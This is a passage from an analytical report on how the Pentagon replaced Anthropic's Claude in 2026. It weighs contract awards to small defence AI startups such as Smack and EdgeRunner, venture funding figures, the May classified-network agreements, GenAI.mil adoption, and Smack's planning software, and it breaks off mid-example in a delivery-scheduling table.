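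Still, the approval lets Navy programmes use EdgeRunner's platform, EdgeRunner OS, with data classified up to Secret, which they could not do when the Reuters story appeared. The Navy has also added the platform to the register of software that the Navy and Marine Corps may use. An Army or Air Force unit would still need its own service's approval. But an approval brings in no money, and a listed product can go unused if no programme pays for it. EdgeRunner did not announce a Navy purchase with the approval, despite its frequent meetings with the Navy that spring.

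EdgeRunner developed its Army model, EdgeRunner-Camo, with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. It fine-tuned the model on Army data, including data from CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The partners plan to keep working together and to put the models on EdgeRunner's platform and other systems. Access to that data is valuable to a company that sells military models, and a rival without an Army partner would struggle to get it. Neither partner mentioned a payment or an order.

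The earlier agreements with the Army and Air Force laboratories are similar. They are Cooperative Research and Development Agreements, under which a government laboratory can share its staff, equipment and data with a company but cannot pay it.

### Awards to other small AI companies

Several small or young companies announced much larger awards in 2026 than Smack and EdgeRunner, the two companies Reuters chose to show that the military turned to small AI companies because it had lost Claude. The larger awards were mostly for products that have little to do with Claude. If losing Claude was the reason, the companies that could do its work should have done especially well.

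Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Contract Will Give Military Pilots Access to More AI* (2026) describes a contract that came five days after the Reuters story. Special Operations Command gave Beacon AI $50 million over four years for software that analyses weather, routes and a pilot's actions to help with decisions in flight. The command later signed with Smack, and Beacon's contract is worth nearly seven times the most that Smack can receive.

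Two more awards followed by June. Striveworks, which helps organisations run AI systems, announced an agreement that opens its technology to up to 950,000 defence personnel (OrangeSlices, *DoW awards $70M IDIQ to AIOps leader Striveworks*, 2026). The Army then signed a contract with Rune Technologies for software that predicts what supplies units will need (Chowdhry, *Rune Technologies Wins $99 Million U.S. Army Contract*, 2026). Rune's product is perhaps the closest of these to Smack's, since both help commanders plan with limited resources.

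The Space Force, which is also a customer of EdgeRunner, awarded Slingshot Aerospace a contract for AI that helps personnel train and rehearse missions (Military Embedded Systems' *AI-powered mission readiness contract signed for U.S. Space Force*).

| Company | Customer | Announced | Value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon AI | Special Operations Command | April 2026 | $50 million | Four years |
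| Striveworks | Several defence agencies | April 2026 | $70 million | Two years |
| Rune Technologies | Army | June 2026 | Up to $99 million | Five years |
| Slingshot Aerospace | Space Force | 2026 | $69.2 million | Undisclosed |
| Kaizen | Army | October 2026 | Up to $49 million | Five years |
| EdgeRunner AI | Space Force | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Six months |
| Smack Technologies | Special Operations Command | October 2026 | Up to $7.5 million | Undisclosed |

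Kaizen is the most instructive case because it was new to defence. For nearly four years it sold software to local governments, much of it for parks and recreation departments. It entered the defence market around April 2026 and built the Pentagon's online store for counter-drone equipment under a $15 million award. In October the Army gave it a contract worth up to $49 million (Lawrence, 2026, *After developing Pentagon’s counter-drone marketplace, Kaizen nabs $49M IDIQ from Army*).

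Contracts of this type set a maximum, and the government then orders as much or as little as it wants. Kaizen's first order, for classified work, was for $43 million over five years, so the Army committed most of the maximum at once. That comes to $8.6 million a year, more than the maximum for Smack's whole agreement.

Kaizen's chief executive, Nikhil Reddy, credited the Pentagon with lowering the barrier to entry for smaller companies. The Army said the contract was one of 19 it had awarded so far that let many offices buy the same product through a single agreement. Kaizen makes tools for building workflow applications, and its rise is much more consistent with procurement reform than with a search for a replacement for Claude.

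Most of these figures are ceilings, like Smack's, and the amounts the government has committed are unknown apart from Kaizen's first order. Striveworks had already worked with the military for years, while Smack was founded only in 2024. These awards were also large enough to make the news, and many small AI companies surely got nothing. It is fairer to compare Smack's award with other prototype agreements. In August 2025, six months before the ban, the Army made three of these with Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to fit infantry vehicles with self-driving technology. John (2025), in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, put the total at about $15.5 million, or a little over $5 million per company on average. Smack's $7.5 million is somewhat more but ordinary for a prototype, and small AI companies were already getting such deals while Anthropic was still in favour.

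They were also getting production money. One Pentagon programme helps new technology get from development into the field. In December 2025 the War Department announced that the programme had awarded more than $1 billion in total to small businesses and other companies outside the traditional defence industry.

Smack and EdgeRunner do not stand out among these companies for the money they have received. Their awards show that military customers were interested, but so do the awards to companies that sell pilot aids and supply software. General demand for AI, helped by faster buying, is therefore a more likely explanation for most of the activity than the loss of one supplier. EdgeRunner's security approval may be an exception, because none of the reports on the other companies mentions a similar speedup in clearance. However, companies announce contracts more often than approvals, so other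 speedups may have gone unreported.

### Production contracts

Neither Smack nor EdgeRunner is publicly known to have won a production contract by early December 2026. Smack has talked about production since the spring. When it announced $61 million in new investment in August, Reuters reported that the money would help speed up production of Omega. But Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026) names no military customer that had ordered Omega. A company can spend investors' money preparing its software for wide use long before the military agrees to buy it.

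Markoff told Military Times that he expected to have contracts with all six branches of the armed forces by the end of the year. By late October, Smack had worked with three of them. Its newest customer, Special Operations Command, doesn't count as a fourth because it is a joint command that draws troops from several branches. To meet Markoff's forecast, Smack would need contracts with the Army, the Space Force and the Coast Guard by 31 December.

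The Marine Corps had already bought AI-enabled command software before the dispute began. In September 2025 it announced a licence for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines military data to help commanders direct operations. U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) describes a contract that gives every Marine access, from combat units to the staff of bases at home. In October 2025 Smack delivered its prototype to the same service, and more than a year later it was still waiting for an order.

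## What the investment figures show

While Smack waited for a production order, investors gave it far more money than the military is publicly known to have promised it. Startups raise money by selling shares in rounds, usually a seed round, then a Series A and a Series B. Smack announced two rounds in 2026, less than six months apart, totaling $93 million. EdgeRunner last announced one in 2025.

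| Company | Announced | Round | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner AI | July 2024 | Seed | $5.5 million | Four Rivers Group |
| EdgeRunner AI | 1 May 2025 | Series A | $12 million | Madrona Ventures |
| Smack Technologies | 2 March 2026 | Seed and Series A together | $32 million | Point72 Ventures (seed); Geodesic Capital and Costanoa Ventures (Series A) |
| Smack Technologies | 18 August 2026 | Series B | $61 million | Costanoa Ventures and First In |

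In March, Smack Technologies said it would spend the money on senior technical staff and on developing its products for every branch of the military. In August, it put hardware first, according to *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B* (2026). It wanted to build Alpha, a display worn on the forearm, as well as hire researchers and extend its models to more kinds of military work. Neither announcement mentions Anthropic.

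### Whether the ban brought in the money

Hegseth announced the ban on a Friday, and Smack announced its first $32 million the following Monday. Investors usually need weeks to agree a price with a company, examine its finances and contracts, and have lawyers draw up the documents before a round closes. Smack must therefore have agreed the terms before the ban, and the seed money came earlier still. At most, the ban affected when the company announced the funding.

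Smack's backers gave reasons for investing other than an expectation that Anthropic would lose its place at the Pentagon, although an investor who followed the quarrel closely might have expected that before the ban. *Why We Invested In SMACK*, by Gaspar-Asaoka and Gillespie, explained Geodesic's decision by the founders' combat experience and the days it can take to plan an operation with allies. Storm, writing for Felicis, which invested in both the seed round and the Series A, argued in *The Frontier AI Lab for National Security* that large language models are poorly suited to military planning, which needs models trained in realistic simulations. That argument for investing would have been equally good if the Pentagon had kept Claude.

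By August the ban had had time to influence investors. The Star's *Pentagon pressure drives Smack’s funding round*, a Reuters story, connected the Series B to the break with Anthropic and said the break had turned startups like Smack into "hot commodities". In the story, Markoff attributed Smack's spring conversations with the Marine Corps and the Navy to the break, but did not say that it had brought in investors. The break may have helped indirectly, because a founder can raise money more easily when two armed services are pressing him to speed up production.

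The list of investors gives some reason to doubt that the ban suddenly made Smack desirable. Smack named 11 investors in August, and nine of them, including both lead investors, had also appeared in the March announcement. Only Nomi Capital and Sapphire Ventures were new. If the ban had had that effect, one might expect an outside firm to have led the round. Existing investors do sometimes move early to keep outsiders from getting a large share, so the list isn't conclusive. But Greg Sands of Costanoa, which helped lead both the Series A and the Series B, was not looking for a substitute for Claude. He said in August that nobody could win a major war by fine-tuning a commercial language model, and that the right model was more likely to be small and based on physics.

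Smack's valuation would be better evidence, but the company did not disclose it. If investors received a tenth of the company for their $61 million, they valued it at $610 million, or at $244 million if they received a quarter. A large rise in valuation between the two rounds would suggest that something had changed investors' minds, though the ban would be only one possible cause.

EdgeRunner is a useful comparison because its language models are closer to Claude than Smack's planning software is. EdgeRunner AI (2024) announced its seed round at launch, and its *EdgeRunner Raises $17.5M to Develop Air-Gapped, On-Device AI for the Warfighter* (2025) gives the total after the Series A. No later round has become public. VCBacked's *EdgeRunner AI* (2025), a database page, still listed the Series A as the latest round in June 2026, although it is a weak source that omits the seed round from its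 total.

EdgeRunner may not have needed more money, or may have raised some quietly. But if investors had been looking for replacements for Claude, EdgeRunner should have attracted them at least as easily as Smack did, especially after the Navy approved its software for Secret data in June. Singularity Defense, which makes missile interceptors, announced an $80 million Series A in the same year, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines*, an industry newsletter. That round was larger than Smack's Series B, and the company's product is unrelated to Claude.

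### The boom before the ban

Investors were already spending heavily on both defence and AI startups before the ban, so startups selling AI to the military belonged to two well-funded sectors. Five weeks before the ban, Ruitenberg (2026), in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*, reported that defence startups had just had a record year. CNAS's *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), an essay by the venture investor Mela Louise Norman, put their 2025 total at roughly $40 billion, more than double the year before. AI startups of all kinds took 65.4% of the $320 billion that American venture firms invested in 2025, according to the industry's trade association, NVCA (2026).

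Investment in defence technology firms kept growing in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) cited figures from Crunchbase, a database of private companies, showing that these firms had raised $14.6 billion by mid-June, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025. The average amount raised per month was more than three times that of 2025.

The Crunchbase total for 2025 is less than a quarter of Norman's because the two cover different companies. Norman includes "dual-use" firms, which sell to both civilian and military customers. Some of these raise very large sums for mainly commercial businesses. Figures from different years can therefore be compared only if they come from the same source.

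The ban may have caused some of the growth in 2026, but the timing makes it unlikely to be the main cause. Venture firms put a record $19.8 billion into 262 defence deals in the first quarter, according to another edition of Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines*. Two of those three months had passed before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and investors had probably started negotiating most of the March deals before then. The average deal was about $76 million, which is more than Smack's Series B, although a few very large rounds pull the average up.

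The Information's *Defense Tech Grows Up* attributes the favourable conditions to changes in contracting rules and to America's wars, which have created demand for supplies. These are two of the rival explanations for the military's interest in Smack and EdgeRunner, and they explain investors' interest equally well.

### What a small contract is worth to an investor

Smack's early contracts were small, but they mattered to its investors. Few investors can judge whether planning software would work in a war. A contract shows that military officials have looked at the product and thought it worth paying for. Storm wrote that Smack's contracts with several branches validated the need for its technology.

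Investors also care about the production contract that might follow a prototype. If an investor thinks a $2 million prototype contract has a one-in-ten chance of leading to $500 million in orders, the expected orders are worth $50 million, or 25 times the prototype contract. Raymond and Berkenstock (2026) argue in *Mobilize the Modern Defense Industrial Base* that young companies need conditional contracts more than immediate research money, because the prospect of future revenue lets them raise their next funding round.

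By the same arithmetic, a funding round is weak evidence of military demand. The investor in this example may be right to invest despite expecting a 90% chance of no production order. Venture funds make many such bets and rely on a few large successes to cover the losses on the rest. Washington Harbour Partners, one of the investors Smack named in March, put more than $750 million into the defence industry in 2025, its founder told Axios. Smack's entire $32 million round, which also included at least 11 other investors, equals about 4% of that sum.

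The investors' decision to invest is only partly independent support for what Markoff told Reuters about the Marines and the Navy. Investors check a startup's claims and may speak to its customers, but much of what they know comes from the company, and Markoff probably told them the same things he told Reuters.

Much of the August money is also for Alpha, which the military has not ordered, so investors are betting on future demand. Markoff said in September that Alpha had been in development for about four months and that contracts for it might come within two years (Terrill, 2026, *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display*).

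Smack's growth in staff is likewise a poor measure of its sales, because investors can pay for hiring long before a customer does. The Next Web reported that the company had gone from 19 employees in April to 51 in August and expected to have about 85 by the end of the year, and took this as a sign that demand from its customer was driving the growth. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, a staff of 85 costs about $21 million a year. The most that Special Operations Command may pay under its October agreement would cover about four months of that.

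This arrangement suits the Pentagon. The Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* describes startups as a privately financed reserve for the military, with investors bearing much of the early cost and risk. Officials can therefore encourage a company like Smack, ask for demonstrations and see the product improve while committing very little.

Investors may eventually lose patience. Norman, whose firm invests in defence, wrote that people increasingly describe the sector as overheated. She explained that venture funds typically have ten years to return their investors' money, and that large later funding rounds depend on a visible route to lasting government purchases. Garfinkle's *Defense tech could be entering its awkward teenage years* (July 2026) asked whether the boom was a bubble.

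### Private money and public money

Smack's disclosed contracts are worth about $8.5 million, counting the full $7.5 million from Special Operations Command and $1 million for the two contracts announced in July. On that count, the company has raised about $11 from investors for every dollar of disclosed military work. If the two July contracts are worth $10 million instead, the ratio falls to about five to one.

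Both ratios are rough. They would be lower if they included Smack's other work for the armed services, whose value it has not disclosed, and higher if Special Operations Command spent less than the maximum. EdgeRunner has published no contract values, so its $17.5 million cannot be compared with its contracts.

The usual measure of the sector is the NatSec100, an annual list of 100 privately owned national security companies from the Silicon Valley Defense Group, a nonprofit. The group's *2025 NatSec100* (2025) reported that the listed companies had raised $70.1 billion from private investors over their lifetimes and received $28.6 billion in federal awards, or about $2.50 of private money for each public dollar. For the 2026 list, Defense Tech and Acquisition reports $118.2 billion in private capital and $16 billion in federal money, a ratio of more than seven to one.

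| NatSec100 edition | Private capital raised | Federal money | Private dollars per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $70.1 billion | $28.6 billion | 2.5 |
| 2026 | $118.2 billion | $16 billion | 7.4 |

The $12.6 billion drop between the 2025 and 2026 reports reflects changes in how the figures were compiled, not money the government took back. More than a third of the companies on the 2026 list were new, and the group got its contract data from a new source, the software firm Pryzm. The 2026 figure is a total of obligations, meaning money the government has committed, while the 2025 figure was a total of awards.

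The biggest difference between the two editions is probably SpaceX, which received more than half of the $4.1 billion that the Pentagon spent on the listed companies in 2024 and seems to have left the list since. In *Where do great defense startups go?*, Pickard (2026) found SpaceX on only three of the four annual lists and expected it to go public in 2026, which would make it ineligible. Comparing the two editions therefore cannot show that the gap tripled in a year.

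Even within one edition, the ratio compares private capital, which pays to build a company, with federal money, which mostly pays for its work. A young company normally has much more private capital than federal money, and its investors expect sales to catch up later. The companies on the 2025 list were 8.3 years old on average, while Smack was founded in 2024, so Smack's higher ratio is unsurprising.

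The list also favours companies that have raised a lot of money, because the group ranks them partly on that. Some, like the data company Databricks, raised their money largely to serve businesses. The gap between private and public money is therefore probably wider on the list than among defence suppliers in general.

The group wants the Pentagon to close the gap by choosing winners and giving them larger contracts. Its sponsor, the bank JPMorgan, has a large defence investment programme and would benefit from this. But the same figures could mean that investors have paid too much for companies the military does not need.

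In 2025, before the ban, investors put nearly $40 billion into the listed companies, excluding OpenAI, The Information reported. That is about nine times the $4.3 billion that Defense Daily reported in federal commitments to such companies for fiscal 2025. Private investment in the wider sector had also grown much faster than federal commitments. Competition for federal money has increased too, since the number of companies eligible for the list has risen from about 300 to 1,200 in four years.

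In 2026 the war with Iran made it harder for military commands to buy software they wanted, such as planning tools. Commands buy most of their software from operations and maintenance budgets, which also pay for training and repairs, and the war had drained those budgets by the summer, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition.

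## Who took over the work that Claude had done

Military commands had to replace Claude by the end of the summer, even if they had little money for software. The Pentagon says Claude's work went to OpenAI and other large suppliers, which suggests that the need to replace it did not drive commands to startups such as Smack and EdgeRunner.

### What Claude did

Claude mostly read and summarised data. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, published in Scientific American soon after the designation, quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She described Claude as a chatbot that sat on top of existing software in a few closely controlled parts of the classified systems. It turned large amounts of unsorted data into readable intelligence and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

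The best-known of these places was Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Toh and Mullins, Maven gathers data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools turn the data into targeting recommendations. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Claude was one component of Maven and had reached the classified systems through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that American forces also used Claude through this partnership in the operation to capture Maduro.

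The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, proposed targets and ranked them by priority during the war with Iran, according to McNamee's summary in Capital Brief. This is compatible with Kahn's description, since a model that summarises the data can influence the choice of targets without controlling a weapon. But the military has not disclosed how much of the targeting work Claude did and how much Maven's other tools did.

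Pentagon programmers also used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, according to Circlo, which is a weak source because it is a news aggregator. Officials have named replacements for only some of Claude's work.

| Claude's work | Who took it over |
|---|---|
| Language model inside Maven | OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok |
| Other analysis on classified networks | Probably some of the eight companies with agreements from May 2026; the Pentagon has given no breakdown |
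| Writing software | Undisclosed |
| A planned place on GenAI.mil, which Claude never took up | ChatGPT and Grok, alongside Google's Gemini |

Palantir kept Maven and only had to replace the model inside it. A source close to the company told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, but the magazine expected the hardest part to be rewiring everything that people had built around the old one. Palantir needed another general-purpose language model approved for classified networks. The large AI companies already sold general-purpose models and were negotiating for the approvals.

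### The agreements of 1 May

OpenAI moved first. Late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced the ban, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Google signed a deal for classified work in late April, a source told Reuters, whose story Dawn published as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026).

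On the morning of 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, bringing the total to eight, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Stories that give the total as seven date from before Oracle joined.

The agreements cover IL6 and IL7, the latter a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use", the standard at the centre of the quarrel with Anthropic. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as one for "lawful use".

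Signing an agreement did not mean that a company's AI was in use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract while others were still settling details. The department gave no prices or start dates. DefenseScoop asked for more information, but its article *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish which of the eight already had authorisation for the classified networks.

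Some of the eight were also not direct replacements for Claude. Michael told CNBC that the group included makers of proprietary models, open-source suppliers and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS", whose data centres run other companies' models as well as their own. Kahn called the agreements long overdue. She expected them to help a great deal with paperwork such as forms and talking points, which would make the typical use of a frontier model at the Pentagon far more routine than targeting.

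### Reflection AI

Reflection is the only company on the list that might suggest a turn to startups. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded it in early 2024, so it is about as old as Smack and EdgeRunner, but it has raised far more money. It had raised $130 million by its launch in March 2025, then $2 billion that October and roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026, according to a timeline by FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies. The total, about $4.6 billion, is some 50 times what Smack has raised and more than 260 times what EdgeRunner has. In an interview listed by Reflection AI, Laskin confirmed that investors had valued the company at $25 billion, excluding their latest investment.

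Reflection had released little when it signed up to supply the Pentagon's most secret networks. Three weeks later it still had no public frontier open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). It announced its first, Beam, on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Outsiders could not test the product until more than five months after the deal, though the department may have seen unreleased models.

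Open weights address one of the worries behind the dispute, because the military can keep a copy of the model that its developer cannot withdraw. But Beam is far too big for the hardware that EdgeRunner's software runs on. Its 501 billion parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, many times what an ordinary laptop has. Beam also trails the best Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Beam scored 80.1 in Reflection's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 88.3.

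Michael said the agreements diversified the Pentagon's suppliers, but Reflection depends on two of the other seven companies. It has agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing power from SpaceX, and Nvidia already holds an $800 million stake in Reflection. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the two companies were in early talks about Nvidia investing more or buying Reflection outright. If Nvidia buys Reflection, the only young company among the eight will belong to one of the largest.

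Reporters use the word "startup" loosely. Reuters called Anthropic a startup in its story on the May agreements, and Bloomberg called OpenAI one in February. In that sense, the Pentagon replaced one startup with another. Reuters also said in that story that the falling-out had opened opportunities for small defence AI startups, but none of the companies in the announcement was small.

### GenAI.mil

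GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, so it took over none of what Claude had done on the classified networks. But Claude was due to join it, and many more people can use it than could ever use Claude on a classified system. It opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By 1 May, over 1.3 million of them had used it and had sent tens of millions of prompts, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

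Those figures suggest light use. Those who "have used" the service presumably include people who tried it once. Even if "tens of millions" meant 99 million, the average user would have sent about 76 prompts in five months, or fewer than four a week. The department also credited GenAI.mil with cutting many tasks from months to days, but gave no example.

In December, officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal. Newer Gemini models arrived in April (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August, both approved for IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon intended its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one early use was filling out travel forms.

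OpenAI needed almost nine months to get from an official promise to a working product on an unclassified service, even as a large company with Hegseth's support. Slow approvals evidently affect large companies as well as small ones.

The department wants to extend GenAI.mil to classified work. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, said it would add models at IL6 and IL7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). If it does, anyone with a connection to the Secret network could use a frontier model at no cost to their unit. EdgeRunner would then find it harder to sell a language model to those users, though not to users without a connection.

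### How far the migration got

Trump's order gave the Pentagon until 27 August to stop using Claude, and the chief information officer's 180-day deadline fell in early September. Michael told a small group of reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. By his account, the department missed both deadlines, though not by much if the rest of the work moved on schedule. He did not say how the 90% was measured, and counting users could give a very different figure from counting systems.

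Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But on 25 May The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven. The switch therefore probably happened in early summer, around when the Navy approved EdgeRunner's software for Secret data.

No known public source confirms that the department finished by October. On 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. But the news reports they cite for the struggle date from March, six months before Michael's statement, and are poor evidence about the autumn. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos also complicates any claim that the department had finished.

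### What users reported

In the spring, Pentagon staffers, former officials and IT contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. Reuters did not say how many people it had asked. Some staff went back to analysing large datasets in Excel, according to Circlo, and the loss of Claude Code frustrated developers. In early May, Federal News Network reported that military users had been slow to phase out Anthropic's tools.

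Some of this reluctance may have come mostly from familiarity with Claude rather than from its quality. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months had learned which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to lose by switching because they had built their workflows around Claude.

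The Pentagon has run one structured comparison of the replacements. A senior official told Bloomberg that around 2 March the Pentagon began asking 25 "power users" from five regional commands, who already relied heavily on its AI tools, to try rival models. These included OpenAI's and Google's, but the official named none from a small company.

The models gave different answers to the same prompts, and users got better results when they worded prompts differently for each model. Some users had expected to prefer Claude, but the official said they resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. The official would not share scores or rankings and did not say whether Claude was among the models tested. Because the tests ran on a platform separate from Maven, they could not show how well a model worked with Maven's data. The sample is also small. If 15 of 25 people preferred one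 model to another, that could easily be chance.

By September Michael was more positive, saying that Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked it much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He did not say how many users, and he was the official in charge of the switch. The comparison was probably also unfair to Anthropic, since users would have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude they had before the ban.

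Two officials with access to GenAI.mil also spoke to Vincent anonymously. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The other paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems.

The official in that second account blamed the limits of GenAI.mil rather than its models. The official could not connect it to other software or to an inbox, or build agents with it. Yet the War Department had reported in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the service. Perhaps the official meant agents that can act inside other programs, and the department was counting something simpler, such as saved instructions for a chatbot.

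In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, Mitchell (2026) reported on a 5 November panel at which two officials discussed where AI was helping. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said AI had proved useful for recognising targets, where it had taken a huge burden off human analysts. But he said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI could speed up research and data searches. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI was most useful for taking over low-value tasks, and mentioned personnel and logistics management.

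Neither man compared suppliers, so their remarks are not evidence of how well ChatGPT is doing Claude's former work. They do suggest that this work was limited. If no model could do an analyst's work in November, Claude was presumably not doing it in February either. The military had lost a tool for reading and summarising quickly, and several companies could supply another.

### Whether Smack and EdgeRunner replaced Claude

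Smack's software produces possible plans for a commander, while Claude answered questions and summarised information on almost any subject. Both can help a planning staff, but a unit that lost Claude could not have used Smack's prototype to summarise intelligence reports or write code.

The best evidence that a startup took over Claude's work comes from the Marine Corps. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that on 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith, the director of the Marines' Project Dynamis, said they would not be using Claude in Maven. Markoff says the Marines' new urgency about the prototype from his company, Smack, came in the same weeks. However, the Marines had ordered that prototype a year earlier, when they could still have used Claude. They also kept their licence for Maven, which soon had other language models. They probably wanted something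 from Smack in the spring that neither Claude nor its successors gave them.

EdgeRunner's product is closer to Claude because it is also a language model that answers questions and drafts documents. But its Space Force contract covers only unclassified work, and no known purchase has followed the Navy's approval for Secret data. The eight companies in the May agreements are to serve both IL6 and IL7 across the department. OpenAI already had an agreement for classified work three months before the Navy approved EdgeRunner.

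GenAI.mil and Maven also operate on a much larger scale than Smack. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users by May, and Maven is available to every Marine, while Smack was still building prototypes in October.

Some of EdgeRunner's potential customers did not have access to Claude even before the ban. EdgeRunner designs its models for users such as a ship's crew that has lost its satellite link and so cannot reach Claude or ChatGPT. An officer working in Maven, by contrast, could switch from Claude to ChatGPT within the same program.

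## Smack's planning software

Omega, Smack's main product, is software for fires planning, which means deciding what to strike, with which weapons and in what order. Markoff did this work in 2016 during the battle for Mosul, where he told Cerebral Valley his team worked out its strikes on whiteboards and drew its schedules in PowerPoint. Almost everything publicly known about Omega comes from him or his company, so most of what follows describes what the software is meant to do.

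### What Omega and Alpha are for

Smack let a reporter watch a 14-minute demonstration that it usually reserves for generals. According to Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026), a commander first uploads intelligence and planning documents, then selects details such as units and boundaries. Omega generates high-level plans, lists the pros and cons of each, and produces the detailed work they require. The commander can adjust the results.

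Markoff told Vincent that Omega uses a single plan to link objectives to the tactics that achieve them and the tasks that carry out those tactics. For example, the objective might be to open a stretch of coast to friendly ships. One tactic would be to blind the coastal radars before attacking the missile launchers, and one task would be for a particular aircraft to hit a particular radar at 02:10. If that aircraft turns back, software that has recorded the strike's purpose can look for another way to blind the radar, or delay the attacks that depend on the radar being blinded.

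Omega is supposed to repair a plan in seconds when something goes wrong. Markoff's examples include a sudden change in the weather and an aircraft that has to turn back with a faulty sensor. The hard part is fixing the plan without changing when the weapons land, because in a large attack each weapon may have to arrive within 10 seconds of its set time.

Alpha, the forearm display, is meant to bring the same kind of planning to troops in the field. It would replace the whiteboard that Markoff used to wear on his arm, and show enemy positions and options for what to do next. Troops who lost contact with headquarters would still have the commander's goals and constraints, and know what neighbouring units had agreed to do.

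Alpha is at a much earlier stage than Omega. Smack Technologies listed it as one of two "product suites" in March, about two months before Markoff said development began, though the company may have meant the software alone. The Star reported that in August the company was aiming for 10 to 20 prototypes within six months. Markoff gave Terrill a looser target of a working prototype within a year. He said the hardware was the easy part and working out what information a soldier needs was harder.

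### Planning by search and by trial and error

Omega runs on a set of small models that use methods ranging from classical planning to deep reinforcement learning, Markoff told Vincent.

In classical planning, a program receives a description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) explain in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* that this is not enough for a battle, because the basic method does not fully cover scheduling with limited resources or choosing routes, and in war these affect each other. For instance, a unit may need a longer route to avoid the enemy, which changes when it arrives and therefore what it can do there.

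A small example with deadlines shows what the search involves. Three transport aircraft are loaded and ready at 06:00. Each carries one load at a time and needs an hour at base to reload between trips. Unloading takes no time.

| Delivery | Flight each way | Deadline | First plan | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies | 1 hour | 08:00 | Aircraft 1, arrives 07:00 | Aircraft 1, arrives 07:00 |
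| Ammunition | 2 hours | 09:00 | Aircraft 2, arrives 08:00 | Aircraft 2, arrives 08:00 |
| Fuel | 3 hours | 12:00 | Aircraft 3, arrives 09:00 | Aircraft 1, second trip, arrives 12:00 |
| Food | 2 hours | 13:00 | Aircraft 1, second trip, arrives 11:00 | Aircraft 2, second trip, arrives 13:00 |

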